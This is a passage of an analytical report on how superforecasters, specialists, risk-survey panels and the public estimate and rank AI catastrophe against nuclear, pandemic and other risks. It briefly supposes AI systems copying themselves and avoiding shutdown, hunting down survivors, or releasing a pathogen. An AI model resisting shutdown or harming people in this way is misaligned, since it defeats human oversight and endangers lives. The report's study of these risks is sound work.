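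The nuclear case also shows that a blank doesn't always suggest a small risk. The government keeps some highly sensitive subjects out of the public register. A full-scale nuclear attack on Britain is probably one of them, since the attack on the UK mainland that the guide names is a conventional one. Few readers would think the government considers a nuclear attack unimportant, because they know Britain spends billions of pounds a year deterring one. They have no similar knowledge about AI, so a blank can give them the impression that its risks are small.

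A rough estimate of the risk of nuclear war can be useful even though it is probably wrong. Hellman's range implies a chance of between 9 and 60 per cent over 30 years. Anyone who accepts that range can rank nuclear war above a supereruption, at 0.2 per cent, without knowing which end is closer to the truth. AI is harder to rank. If credible estimates of an AI catastrophe over the same period ran from 0.01 to 10 per cent, some would be below the supereruption's figure and others above it, so they would not settle which risk is more likely. RAND therefore had good reason not to rank AI by probability.

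It had less reason to rule out planning for recovery. For nuclear war, whose likelihood is also deeply uncertain, Willis and colleagues recommended stocks of food and medical supplies and arrangements to keep the government running. The UK similarly prepares for consequences that many emergencies share, such as the loss of essential services. An AI disaster that cut off electricity, water or food would call for many of the same supplies, and officials could buy them without first agreeing on how likely such a disaster is.

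## Specialists and generalist forecasters on catastrophe

Willis and colleagues did not give AI a probability because they thought experts who lack evidence can only report their impressions. The Forecasting Research Institute had already collected such impressions, on a single scale, from 89 superforecasters and 80 experts in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June to October 2022.

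About 30 of the experts worked on AI, and the others mostly worked on biological risk, nuclear weapons or existential risk in general. A median for "experts" therefore mixes several fields, and a median for AI specialists comes from only those 30 or so people. The organisers recruited the superforecasters with Good Judgment Inc., a forecasting company. They found the experts by advertising and by approaching existential-risk organisations, university departments and research laboratories.

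### How the tournament worked

Participants first forecast alone, then joined online teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts to debate the answers. In the third stage, the organisers merged each superforecaster team with an expert team, and in the last they showed the merged teams other teams' forecasts and reasoning. Participants could submit new forecasts after each stage. Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, reports that participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament, which had 59 questions.

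A prize for correctly predicting human extinction gives forecasters no incentive, because nobody would be alive to collect it. Shortly before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting contests suit such questions badly because the stakes are extreme, feedback is slow, and there are few early signs of who is right. The organisers therefore offered prizes for accuracy only on questions about 2024 and 2030. For later dates they used reciprocal scoring, in which participants also predict the answers of the other superforecasters and experts and earn more for closer predictions. They also gave prizes for well-argued written explanations.

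The tournament set a high threshold for a catastrophe, which had to kill more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years. The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, doubts that anything in recorded history would meet it, because the Mongol conquests and the Black Death each killed about a fifth of humanity, but over decades.

The organisers kept questions about pathogens, unlike those about other threats, out of the team discussions because they worried that people debating how a disease might kill billions would write down ideas an attacker could use. They asked these questions in surveys before and after the tournament instead. Only seven biological specialists completed the second survey.

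### Forecasts for 2100

The table gives median forecasts for 2100 from the end of the tournament. Each specialist figure comes from people who work on that threat, so the AI specialists' answers appear only in the AI row. The expert figures for all causes come from experts in every field.

| Threat | Catastrophe: superforecasters | Catastrophe: specialists | Extinction: superforecasters | Extinction: specialists |
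|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.85% | 0.0018% | 0.01% |
| All causes | 9.05% | 20% (all experts) | 1% | 6% (all experts) |

The AI figures come from a post that Hadshar wrote with the Forecasting Research Institute, the nuclear figures from the institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk*, and the pathogen figures from Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* Clancy, who worked from the organisers' full report, gives different figures for the experts' two catastrophe forecasts on pathogens, 4 per cent and 1.5 per cent, possibly because these include experts from other fields.

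Superforecasters ranked AI differently depending on how severe the outcome was. They gave nuclear weapons the highest probability of causing a catastrophe, almost twice AI's, but gave AI the highest probability of causing extinction, five times that of nuclear weapons. They seem to have thought that about one AI catastrophe in six would end in extinction, compared with about one nuclear catastrophe in fifty. Alexander's explanation is that people in bunkers and on remote islands would probably survive a nuclear war, whereas an AI system might hunt down the survivors. Some of the tournament's teams doubted this, because millions of people live in remote places and an AI system would have little reason to make the great effort needed to kill them.

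AI and nuclear weapons are close in expected deaths. If one person held all the superforecasters' median views, and humanity numbered 8 billion, extinction would account for 30 million expected deaths from AI and 6 million from nuclear weapons. That person would also see a 1.75 per cent chance of a smaller AI catastrophe and a 3.93 per cent chance of a smaller nuclear one. If each of those killed 10 per cent of humanity, total expected deaths would be 44 million from AI and 37 million from nuclear weapons. If each killed 20 per cent, the totals would be 58 million from AI and 69 million from nuclear weapons. The totals would be equal at about 14 per cent, but the tournament had no question about how many people a smaller catastrophe would kill.

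AI comes first in both of the specialists' columns. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because AI specialists judged AI and nuclear specialists judged nuclear weapons, so a threat will rank higher if its specialists are more pessimistic in general. The same problem affects the lower places. Williams reports that every group in the tournament put biological risk below both AI and nuclear weapons, yet the table ranks engineered pathogens above nuclear weapons for extinction. Those two figures came from different groups, one of seven people and one of thirteen.

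Whether AI divided the groups most depends on how you measure the gap. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the organisers say that superforecasters and experts were furthest apart on AI in percentage points. The table supports this, with a gap of almost ten points on AI catastrophe. As a ratio, the gap is largest by far for extinction by an engineered pathogen, where the specialists' figure is a hundred times the superforecasters'. For AI extinction it is eight times, about the same as for nuclear extinction.

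The superforecasters' extinction estimates for AI, nuclear weapons and both kinds of pathogen add up to 0.47 per cent, less than half of the 1 per cent they gave for all causes. The organisers asked about the total separately, and these figures are medians, which need not add up. Still, either superforecasters saw about as much danger in threats the tournament did not name as in those it did, or their small estimates were inconsistent.

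### Why argument changed so little

Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active, and several blame the format. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, thought participants spread their efforts to persuade each other too thinly over 59 questions. He would have preferred to argue about a few central ones, such as how suddenly AI might pass human level. In the comments under the institute's announcement, others complained of anonymous usernames, hastily written notes and waits of more than a week for a reply. One had spent 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast and had forgotten their reasoning by the time feedback came.

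Karger and colleagues offer a less comfortable explanation, which is that participants may have been looking for evidence to support what they already thought, and doing so more freely on questions about the distant future, where nobody would catch them out. This would help explain why they didn't move towards one another, as they should have if they had been weighing evidence methodically. The strongest believers in AI risk did give especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. They also overestimated how high other people's long-run forecasts for AI would be.

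The first of these findings has an innocent explanation. Someone who thinks AI will become dangerous only when it is much more capable should give a low risk estimate for the near future and a high one for 2100. The second is harder to explain away, because it concerns what other people had in mind. But both findings are about the worried side, and they do not show why superforecasters didn't change their estimates either.

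People who weigh arguments fairly can still disagree. At the end of the tournament, the median AI specialist put the odds of extinction by AI at about 1 to 32 (3 per cent) and the median superforecaster at about 1 to 262 (0.38 per cent), a factor of eight. If both accept an argument that makes the odds five times higher, the specialist's estimate rises to 13 per cent and the superforecaster's to 1.9 per cent. Both have responded correctly, but their odds still differ by a factor of eight, and the gap between their probabilities has grown from under three percentage points to more than eleven. To converge, they would have to treat each other's opinions as evidence in themselves, which means trusting each other's judgement.

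### The 2023 follow-up

A bad format would be the easiest of these problems to fix, and in April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried a better one. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* reports the results. Eleven people sceptical of AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, spent eight weeks discussing it with eleven people concerned about it. They read background material, argued online and held video calls. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. This time the question was about existential catastrophe by 2100, which the institute defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

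The median sceptic's forecast rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, and the median concerned participant's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. The debate accounted for little of this small change. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three attributed it to the attention that AI risk had begun to receive from politicians and the public after the release of GPT-4. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain why the forecasts stayed so far apart.

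The institute had asked both groups to look for cruxes, questions whose answers, usually by 2030, would change their minds most. A sceptic who starts at 1 per cent might find an event with a one-in-five chance of happening that would raise the figure to 3.4 per cent if it happened and lower it to 0.4 per cent if it didn't. The institute would count that as a strong crux, but it would leave the sceptic far from 20 per cent. One of the best cruxes the groups found was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. On average, learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points.

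The two sides mostly agreed about the next few years, and they agreed that powerful AI is probably coming. The median sceptic gave a 90 per cent chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant areas, and the median concerned participant gave 88 per cent. The groups disagreed about how long AI would then take to become far more capable than people in everything, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The concerned group's median estimate of when AI would replace humans as the main force deciding the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

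The two groups started from different assumptions. Sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group thought first of what happened to large mammals on most continents when a cleverer species, humans, arrived. The concerned group was also more willing to trust a theoretical argument with many steps, whereas the sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour demonstrated in a real system. When the institute widened the question to cover the next thousand years and other severe harms, such as a halving of the population or very low well-being, the median forecasts were 40 per cent for the concerned group and 30 per cent for the sceptics.

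The institute chose these 22 people because they disagreed, and it found the concerned ones through staff at Open Philanthropy, the project's funder, and through the effective altruism movement. The group therefore does not show how opinion divides among specialists. "Sceptic" is also a relative term, since several sceptics called their own forecasts worryingly high, and one thought a 1 per cent chance of most of humanity dying should lead to the same policies as a 25 per cent chance.

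### The accuracy check of 2025

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, counting the parts of each question separately. The organisers compare the groups' scores in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Superforecasters and specialists answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate. Among these groups, the best and worst were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

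Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than specialists. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual results on three tests of language models (MATH, MMLU and QuALITY) and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

| Result | Superforecasters | AI specialists |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, a mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% |
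| MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Each result alone favours the specialists by a factor of between two and four, which is solid evidence that they had a better idea of how fast AI would advance. Multiplying these factors gives about 65, but that figure overstates the evidence because the results are not independent, since the rapid improvement of language models contributed to all of them.

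This ought to raise the superforecasters' figures for 2100 a little, but it can't close the gap. Hadshar reports that, in a survey after the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning cheap AI systems that can fully replace human labour, would exist by 2070. The superforecasters who answered raised their median for extinction by AI from 0.225 to 1 per cent, and the AI specialists raised theirs from 2 to 6 per cent. Even with both groups making the same assumption about the speed of progress, the specialists' median was still six times as high.

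The organisers also found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on the resolved short-run questions and their forecasts of risk by 2100, so accuracy so far doesn't show whose long-run forecasts to trust. The questions for 2030 may be more informative, because some of them concern the dispute itself. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1 per cent chance, while specialists gave it 9 per cent.

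Humanity's survival to 2100 would not settle the disagreement either. A forecaster who put the risk of extinction by then at 0.38 per cent gave survival a probability of 99.62 per cent, and one who put the risk at 3 per cent gave survival 97 per cent. Survival would therefore favour the first forecaster by a factor of only 1.03.

The organisers' other possible guide was the reciprocal scores, which measured how well people predicted others' answers. People with the best scores gave lower risks. Among the top fifth of AI specialists, the median forecast for extinction by AI was 0.24 per cent, compared with 3 per cent among all the AI specialists. But that top fifth was five people, and superforecasters scored better only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small group who often discuss forecasts together.

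### Why specialists and generalists differ

The simplest explanation is that specialists know more. The AI results support this, as does the survey of AI researchers in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, where those least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Alexander says that many participants had probably never encountered the arguments about AI extinction, and that they could not absorb them in a few months while also discussing dozens of other questions.

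The tournament's specialists may not have known much more than the superforecasters, though. McCluskey did not notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning among the experts on his part of the tournament. Nuclear expertise made no visible difference to estimates of nuclear catastrophe, since the 13 nuclear specialists and the 45 experts from other fields both gave a median of 8 per cent, twice the superforecasters' figure. The nuclear specialists were higher than the other experts only on extinction (0.55 per cent against 0.19), which depends heavily on how severe a nuclear winter would be. Participants who gave high risks for AI also tended to give high risks for pathogens and nuclear war, which suggests that their estimates reflected a general outlook more than knowledge of any one field.

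Williams also found it odd that the biological specialists gave a much higher chance of extinction by an engineered pathogen than superforecasters did. The two groups gave fairly similar answers when the organisers asked how many deadly laboratory leaks and biological attacks to expect by 2050, and the specialists expected fewer attacks causing more than 100,000 deaths than the superforecasters did. The specialists may have been thinking of routes to disaster that the questions left out, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen by itself, or they may never have connected their extinction estimate with the events that would have to cause it.

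Another explanation is that people who fear a risk choose to study it. About 42 per cent of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, against 9 per cent of superforecasters, according to figures quoted under the institute's announcement. The effective altruism movement has long treated preventing extinction as a priority. Experts also dropped out at a higher rate (51 per cent against 19), so those who stayed may have been unusually committed to the subject. Williams warns that even the full group of biological specialists was probably not representative of their field.

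Selection can't be the whole explanation, because the same specialists gave natural pathogens a slightly lower chance of causing a catastrophe than superforecasters did. One would not expect that from people drawn to the field by fear of disease. Selection also doesn't show who is right, since a doctor who studies cancer because the evidence alarmed her may still be correct about cancer. The survey of AI researchers is ambiguous in the same way, because reading about AI safety may make people worried, but people may also read about it because they are already worried. Superforecasters are a selected group as well. They earned the title on questions about the next year or two, and the world usually changes little in that time.

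Generalists may therefore lean too heavily on past frequencies. The sceptics of 2023 openly reasoned from how slowly most things change, and McCluskey met many superforecasters who saw recent progress in AI as another round of the hype that had led to disappointment before. Relying on past frequencies generally works well, though. In the accuracy check, individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat simple rules that assumed no change or extended the current trend. Specialists expected more change than superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median forecast was 0.32 million among superforecasters and 0.60 million among specialists.

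Natural pandemics count against this explanation. The tournament's teams most often put the historical chance of a disease killing more than 1 per cent of humanity at about 0.3 per cent a year, which implies a 20 to 24 per cent chance by 2100. Superforecasters gave about 4 per cent and biological specialists about 8. Both groups discounted the historical rate because of vaccines, antibiotics and better surveillance, and the superforecasters discounted it more. Human extinction has no historical frequency, so each side picks a comparison from the past. The sceptics cited earlier technologies that disappointed, and the concerned group cited animals that humans wiped out.

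Tiny probabilities are also hard to state. When the institute asked members of the public for the odds of extinction and gave some examples of very unlikely events, their estimates were about a million times lower than when it asked for percentages. An employee of the institute, speaking personally, thought that experts with settled views and superforecasters used to probabilities would be much less sensitive to wording, but nobody had tested this. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, an analysis of the answers to four extinction questions, reports that between five and ten people answered exactly zero on each, most of them superforecasters. Taken literally, a zero means that no evidence could change the person's mind, which is probably not what they meant.

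Wording could therefore explain some of the difference between 3 per cent and 0.38 per cent. It can hardly explain the difference between 12 per cent and 2 per cent on AI catastrophe, because people regularly use numbers of that size.

The choice between experts and superforecasters matters in practice. Clancy built an economic model to test whether faster scientific progress is worth the danger of new man-made diseases. Using the tournament's results, Clancy estimated that the experts' annual extinction risk from such diseases was 140 times the superforecasters'. In one version of the model, the experts' figures make the danger outweigh the benefits if humanity's future is worth more than about 100 years of present welfare, while with the superforecasters' figures the future would have to be worth vastly more. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters. Alexander, whose estimate for extinction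 by AI was 33 per cent, lowered it to between 20 and 25 per cent after seeing the results. He did not lower it further because McCluskey's account of the discussions had not impressed him.

### Newer forecasts

The tournament ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and some later forecasts of AI risk are higher. Alexander reports that on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, the forecast chance of an AI catastrophe rose from 6 per cent in the summer of 2022 to 15 per cent a year later. If superforecasters had raised their forecasts by the same factor, they would have put AI catastrophe at about 5 per cent, above their 4 per cent for nuclear weapons, and AI would have come first on both their lists. But when the institute asked a few of the tournament's forecasters again in May 2023, they mostly kept their old answers.

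Specialists and generalists were much closer together in a 2025 study of a narrower question. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biosecurity and biology, along with top generalist forecasters, how likely people were to cause a large epidemic in 2028. The median expert put the chance at 0.3 per cent, or 1.5 per cent if language models reached certain abilities, and the generalists gave similar answers. The question was close in time and tied to a specific test, unlike the question of extinction by 2100.

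Specialists and generalist forecasters agreed that the AI abilities in question would take until 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, but some arrived within months of the survey. OpenAI's o3 model already matched a team of leading virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. By the specialists' own estimates, that result should have raised the yearly risk fivefold.

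The most recent figures comparing AI with other threats are again from Metaculus. *The Economics of p(doom)* reports that in March 2026 Metaculus users gave a mean estimate of 5 per cent for extinction or near-extinction by 2100, of which AI contributed about 3 points. All other causes together make up the remaining 2 points, so AI ranks first however those are divided. Superforecasters also ranked AI first for extinction in 2022, but gave it about an eighth of the probability that Metaculus users did. Metaculus users are not screened for accuracy, as superforecasters are, or chosen for their knowledge, as specialists are, and Alexander notes that the site is especially popular with people who already worry about existential risk.

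## What professional panels and the public respond to

Most people who answer the large surveys are experienced professionals in business, insurance, government and universities who rate risks far outside their own work. They are not superforecasters. AI rose sharply in several of their rankings in 2026, which may reflect something they learned about AI or just that they had heard more about it.

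### Who the experts are

| Survey | Respondents | Makeup |
|---|---|---|
| World Economic Forum, 2026 | 1,302 | Business 38%, academia 24%, civil society 13%, government 10%, international organisations 10%, other 5% |
| United Nations, 2026 | 1,300 in 155 countries | People in government, business, civil society, academia and the UN system |
| AXA, experts, 2025 | 3,595 in 57 countries | 82% AXA staff, 18% from its professional networks |
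| AXA, public, 2025 | 23,000 in 18 countries | Adults, representative of each country by age, gender and occupation |
| Allianz, 2026 | 3,338 in 97 countries and territories | Customers, brokers, insurance staff and other risk professionals |

AXA uses the word "expert" most loosely. Its staff respondents work mainly in risk management, and it counted all of them as experts, whether or not they had expertise in a particular area. AXA sent out the survey link itself, and the respondents from outside the company were mainly clients and brokers, according to Ipsos' *AXA Future risks survey 2025* (2025).

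The World Economic Forum (WEF) invites people from its own network of decision-makers to take its survey. Just over half of those who answered in 2025 were 50 or older, and 56 per cent lived in Europe or Northern America. Only 7 per cent lived in Southern Asia, home to about a quarter of humanity. The WEF also collects respondents' areas of expertise, but its published profile covers only gender, age, region and type of organisation, so readers can't tell how many of the 1,302 respondents know much about AI. It accepted any response that took at least two minutes and contained at least one answer beyond personal details.

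The United Nations calls its respondents stakeholders, although allAfrica's story from the UN's news service describes them as experts. They average about eight per country. Allianz's panel suits its question best, because Allianz asks people about an industry they know well.

Nobody specialises in both volcanoes and government debt, so a cross-domain ranking needs generalists. The 2022 tournament provides some support for using them, since superforecasters were about as accurate as specialists on the questions resolved so far. But unlike survey respondents, who qualify through a job or a contact, superforecasters had earned their title by forecasting well. Survey respondents' answers are also hard to check, because nobody can later mark a severity rating of 5 out of 7 as right or wrong.

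### Comparing groups

AXA's experts and the public shared only six of their top ten risks in 2025. The public's other four were terrorism and new security threats, pollution, pandemics, and chronic illness, which people can easily imagine happening to them. The experts' other four were natural resources, the economy, energy, and demographic change. AI ranked 4th for the experts and 7th for the public, and it rose on both lists the following year.

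AXA's two groups differ in geography as well as expertise. In the Americas, 603 of the 746 experts came from Colombia, Brazil and Mexico, while 5,000 of the 7,000 members of the public lived in the United States. A gap between experts and the public could therefore partly reflect a gap between Latin Americans and North Americans. Gender also matters, with women in the public sample ranking pandemics 3rd and geopolitical instability only 9th.

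The World Economic Forum reports broad agreement across age groups and types of organisation, and none of the differences it describes involves AI. Over the next two years, respondents under 30 were more worried about misinformation than about geoeconomic confrontation, and those in government and business were especially worried about an economic downturn. Over ten years, the under-30s included biological, chemical and nuclear weapons in their top ten risks, while people in their sixties included armed conflict.

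Small differences between these groups would mean little. Only 77 respondents were 70 or older. If their severity ratings vary as much as in the earlier estimate for the whole sample, the margin of error on their average rating is about 0.34 points, compared with 0.09 for the whole sample. Neighbouring risks are 0.06 points apart, so this group's ranking of AI could be five places too high or too low by chance.

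The UN's regions differ more. In 2024, AI was in the top ten in only two of the seven regions. By 2026, it was also there in Europe and North America, and allAfrica reports growing worry in Eastern and South-Eastern Asia about AI and the power of technology companies. Concern about war rose even more widely. Large-scale war and geopolitical tension were both in the top five in six of the seven regions in 2026, compared with one region two years earlier. When opinion shifts almost everywhere at once, people are probably responding to something visible in all regions, which could be a real change in the world or the same headlines.

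### How fast AI rose

| Respondents | Previous place | Place in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Allianz's risk professionals | 10th in 2025 | 2nd |
| AXA's experts | 4th in 2025 | 1st |
| AXA's public | 7th in 2025 | 2nd |
| WEF, ten-year list | 6th in 2025 | 5th |
| United Nations, Europe and North America | Outside the top ten in 2024 | In the top ten |

Allianz and the WEF both published their risk rankings on 14 January 2026. AI had climbed eight places on the Allianz list and one place on the WEF's. Its rise on the Allianz list helped push business interruption out of the top two for the first time, according to BriefGlance's *AI's Meteoric Rise Reshapes Global Business Risk Landscape in 2026* (2026).

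A change in the mix of regions cannot explain why AI overtook cybersecurity among AXA's experts. In 2025, cybersecurity ranked above AI in all four regions, so reweighting the regions could not have put AI ahead. In 2026, Ipsos lists AI 1st and cyber risks 4th. The mix of people within each region may still have changed, and the list of risks did change, since "Social fragmentation", 7th among experts in 2026, was not one of the 25 options in 2025. But the public, whom Ipsos recruited separately, also moved AI up five places, so the cause probably wasn't peculiar to AXA's staff.

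Part of the difference between AXA and the WEF may come from when they ran their surveys. The WEF's respondents answered between 12 August and 22 September 2025. AXA published its 2026 ranking on 15 October 2026, and had polled in May and June for its 2025 edition. If it kept to that schedule, its experts answered about nine months after the WEF's respondents, a significant gap given how fast AI is developing.

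A survey can also close just before an event that would have changed its results. Most of AXA's 2025 responses arrived before the war between Israel and Iran began on 13 June, and AXA notes that the war therefore had only a limited effect on the results. Geopolitical instability ranked second that year, and might have ranked first if AXA had started polling a month later.

### The test of infectious disease

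Infectious disease is a good test of whether rankings follow danger or attention, because its danger can be judged from Covid-19 without the surveys.

| Date | Survey | Place of infectious disease |
|---|---|---|
| January 2020 | WEF, ten years | 10th by impact; outside the top ten by likelihood |
| 2020 | AXA's experts | 1st |
| 2024 | United Nations | Biorisks 11th and a new pandemic 12th of 28 |
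| 2025 | AXA's experts | Outside the top ten |
| January 2026 | WEF | 27th over two years and 22nd over ten, of 33 |
| September 2026 | United Nations | Outside the top ten in every region |

The WEF's respondents answered the survey for the January 2020 report in autumn 2019, before anyone had heard of Covid-19. They thought a serious outbreak would be very damaging but did not expect one. Buckup (2026) recalls in *What the Global Risks Report 2026 really says* that infectious diseases dominated the WEF's two-year outlook by 2021. That was reasonable, since the pandemic was killing millions of people and would clearly continue to for some time. It was also reasonable to rank the disease lower in the two-year outlook once the emergency ended.

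The ten-year ranking is harder to justify. The world had four well-known influenza pandemics between 1918 and 2019, in 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009, or about one every 25 years. Covid-19 made it five pandemics in 103 years, or about one every 21. Someone who learned from this record would have become slightly more worried about the next pandemic and stayed that way. The WEF's respondents instead rank infectious disease 22nd over ten years, well below its ranking for impact before Covid-19. The two rankings aren't strictly comparable, because the WEF has since changed its list and its question, but they show little sign of a lasting increase in concern.

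The UN's figures are easier to compare because they cover the same 28 risks, two years apart. Biorisks and new pandemics lost the most importance, and biorisks also fell eight places in imminence, Xinhua reports. If the chance of a new pandemic is 2 per cent a year, the chance of at least one by 2050 is about 41 per cent counted from 2024 and 38 per cent counted from 2026. That small drop could not account for the largest fall in importance on the list.

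Vaccines and better surveillance could have reduced the danger, but there is little sign that specialists saw a large improvement between 2024 and 2026. The biosecurity experts surveyed in 2025 expected advances in AI to raise the yearly risk of a man-made epidemic. The UN's respondents and the specialists were answering different questions, but their levels of concern seem to have moved in opposite directions.

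The United Nations attributes the fall to attention, which it says "has shifted" in the six years since the pandemic. Environmental risks other than climate inaction also slipped down the 2026 list, and allAfrica reports that the UN regards them as less visible, not less dangerous, and warns that issues receiving less attention often lose funding. Biodiversity decline dropped the most in the imminence ranking, by 17 places. A respondent who in 2024 expected serious harm from it in 2030 should have seen that harm as two years closer in 2026.

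### News and recent events

Psychologists have long found that people judge a danger to be common if examples come to mind easily. Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, asked Americans how often various things killed people. Participants thought accidents and diseases caused about equally many deaths, but diseases caused roughly 16 times as many. Combs and Slovic (1979), in *Newspaper Coverage of Causes of Death*, then found that two American newspapers printed more than three times as many articles about fatal accidents as about deaths from disease. Accidents were overrepresented relative to disease in both the estimates and the coverage, but this does not prove that the newspapers caused the mistakes, because editors may print more about whatever their readers already fear.

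*Learning about an Infrequent Event* (Gallagher, 2014), a study of flood insurance in the United States, came closer to showing cause and effect. The number of insured households jumped in the year after a flood and then fell steadily back to its old level, though the local risk of flooding had not changed. Insurance also rose, by about a third as much, in places that had stayed dry but received the same television stations as the flooded ones. Households forgot past floods even though, unlike people filling in a survey, they were spending money based on their view of the risk.

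Buckup, a managing director at the WEF, describes the two-year ranking as "highly responsive to unfolding shocks". Buckup's main example of what this leaves out is extreme weather, which fell from 2nd to 4th on the two-year list in 2026 even though insured losses from it now consistently exceed $100 billion a year. Its share of the votes for the current year's most likely crisis also dropped, from 14 to 8 per cent. Buckup attributes both declines to new shocks competing for attention, and says people may also stop seeing something as a future risk once it happens every year. Some of the drop in vote share also occurs because each respondent has only one vote for the current year, so a vote for another risk is one that extreme weather doesn't get.

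A risk sometimes falls in the rankings because the danger has receded. In the 2023 edition, when prices were rising quickly in much of the world, the WEF's respondents ranked a cost-of-living crisis as the top risk for the next two years. Inflation, the closest entry on the later lists, had dropped to 29th by the 2025 edition, when price rises had slowed in most countries.

### Are respondents right to worry more about AI?

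AI's rise in the rankings may be closer to the inflation case than to the pandemic one. AI systems improved greatly in 2025 and 2026, and even the AI specialists in the 2022 tournament had underestimated their progress. AI also changed cybersecurity, which gave respondents good reason to worry more about hacking.

Suppose someone puts the chance of a serious AI disaster within ten years at 5 per cent, or odds of 1 to 19. They then see rapid progress that they consider twice as likely if such a disaster is coming as if it is not. Their odds should double to 2 to 19, a probability of about 9.5 per cent. A change that large could move AI up several places in a survey where many risks have similar scores, but someone who had merely read a lot of articles about AI might give the same answer.

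A year with little news about AI would help distinguish the two explanations. People think less about floods and pandemics between events, although the danger remains. If respondents rated AI highly because of what it can do, their ratings should stay high in a quiet year, since the systems will not have lost any abilities. If they were reacting to news coverage, AI should fall down the list as infectious disease did. There has been no such year since these surveys began listing AI separately, so they cover only its rise.

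More attention to a risk can also correct an earlier mistake. The WEF's respondents were probably paying too little attention to pandemics in the autumn of 2019, and Covid-19 made their ranking more accurate for a while. AI may likewise have been too low on Allianz's list when it was 10th, in which case part of its jump was a correction. A jump in one year does not show which of the two rankings was more accurate.

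Many of AXA's experts seem to be reacting to how quickly AI is emerging as a risk. Among those who named AI as a top risk in 2026, 54 per cent considered it to be emerging rapidly. Speed is a good reason to watch a danger, but it is a poor guide to the danger's size. If the yearly chance of some AI accident rose from one in 100,000 to one in 10,000, it would be growing faster than almost anything else on the list, but a pandemic with a 2 per cent yearly chance would still be 200 times as likely.

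## How the time horizon moves AI up or down

The World Economic Forum (WEF) survey for 2026 ranked AI 8th for the current year, 30th over two years and 5th over ten, all from the same pool of respondents. The 8th place comes from a vote for the single most likely crisis, while the other two come from severity ratings of every risk, so only the 30th and 5th places are directly comparable. The three places therefore don't show a danger that fades by 2028 and then comes back.

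### From 30th to 5th

The WEF gives the scores behind those two places in its chapter on AI. On a scale from 1 to 7, AI averaged 3.50 over two years and 5.28 over ten. That rise of 1.78 points is large for this list. Over ten years, only 0.71 points separate AI in 5th place from geoeconomic confrontation in 19th, which scored 4.57.

| Risk | Place to 2028 | Place to 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 30th | 5th |
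| Biodiversity loss and ecosystem collapse | 26th | 2nd |
| Critical change to Earth systems | 24th | 3rd |
| Misinformation and disinformation | 2nd | 4th |
| State-based armed conflict | 5th | 12th |
| Economic downturn | 11th | 24th |
| Geoeconomic confrontation | 1st | 19th |

AI climbs more places than any other risk between the two-year and ten-year rankings, and biodiversity loss gains the most points. Respondents scored nearly every risk higher over ten years than over two, so a risk has to gain more than most to move up. AI rises along with the slow environmental dangers. The risks that drop are tariffs, wars and recessions, which were in the news when people answered.

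The two-year horizon doesn't always put AI near the bottom, though. The WEF's separate survey of business leaders also covered two years, 2026 and 2027, and AI ranked first in three of the 116 economies and in the top five in 20. Across South-Eastern Asia it ranked as high as fourth. These leaders were choosing threats to their own countries, where lost office jobs may matter more than they do in a list of global risks.

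### When the UN's respondents expected harm

The United Nations (2024) asked respondents when they expected significant harm from AI and frontier technologies, and 42 per cent said in one to seven years (2025 to 2031).

That was the largest share for any risk in that period, and it has sometimes been misread. IISD's *Inaugural Report Identifies AI, Frontier Tech as Top Risks in 2025-2031*, a news item from the International Institute for Sustainable Development, lists AI as the risk "most likely to occur" in those years. The United Nations uses nearly the same words above its own chart. But respondents were choosing when they expected harm, so the 42 per cent is the share who chose that period, not the probability of harm. AI's lead was also tiny, since a new pandemic had 41 per cent and the margin of error on each figure is about three points.

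The problem is clearest in the chart's last period, 2040 to 2050, where a space-based event leads with 35 per cent, although the same respondents ranked it last of 28 on importance. They probably didn't expect an asteroid or a huge solar storm in the 2040s. The form had no box for "never", so someone who thought a risk would never do serious harm had to tick a distant date or "Don't know", and the UN left the "Don't know" answers out of its percentages.

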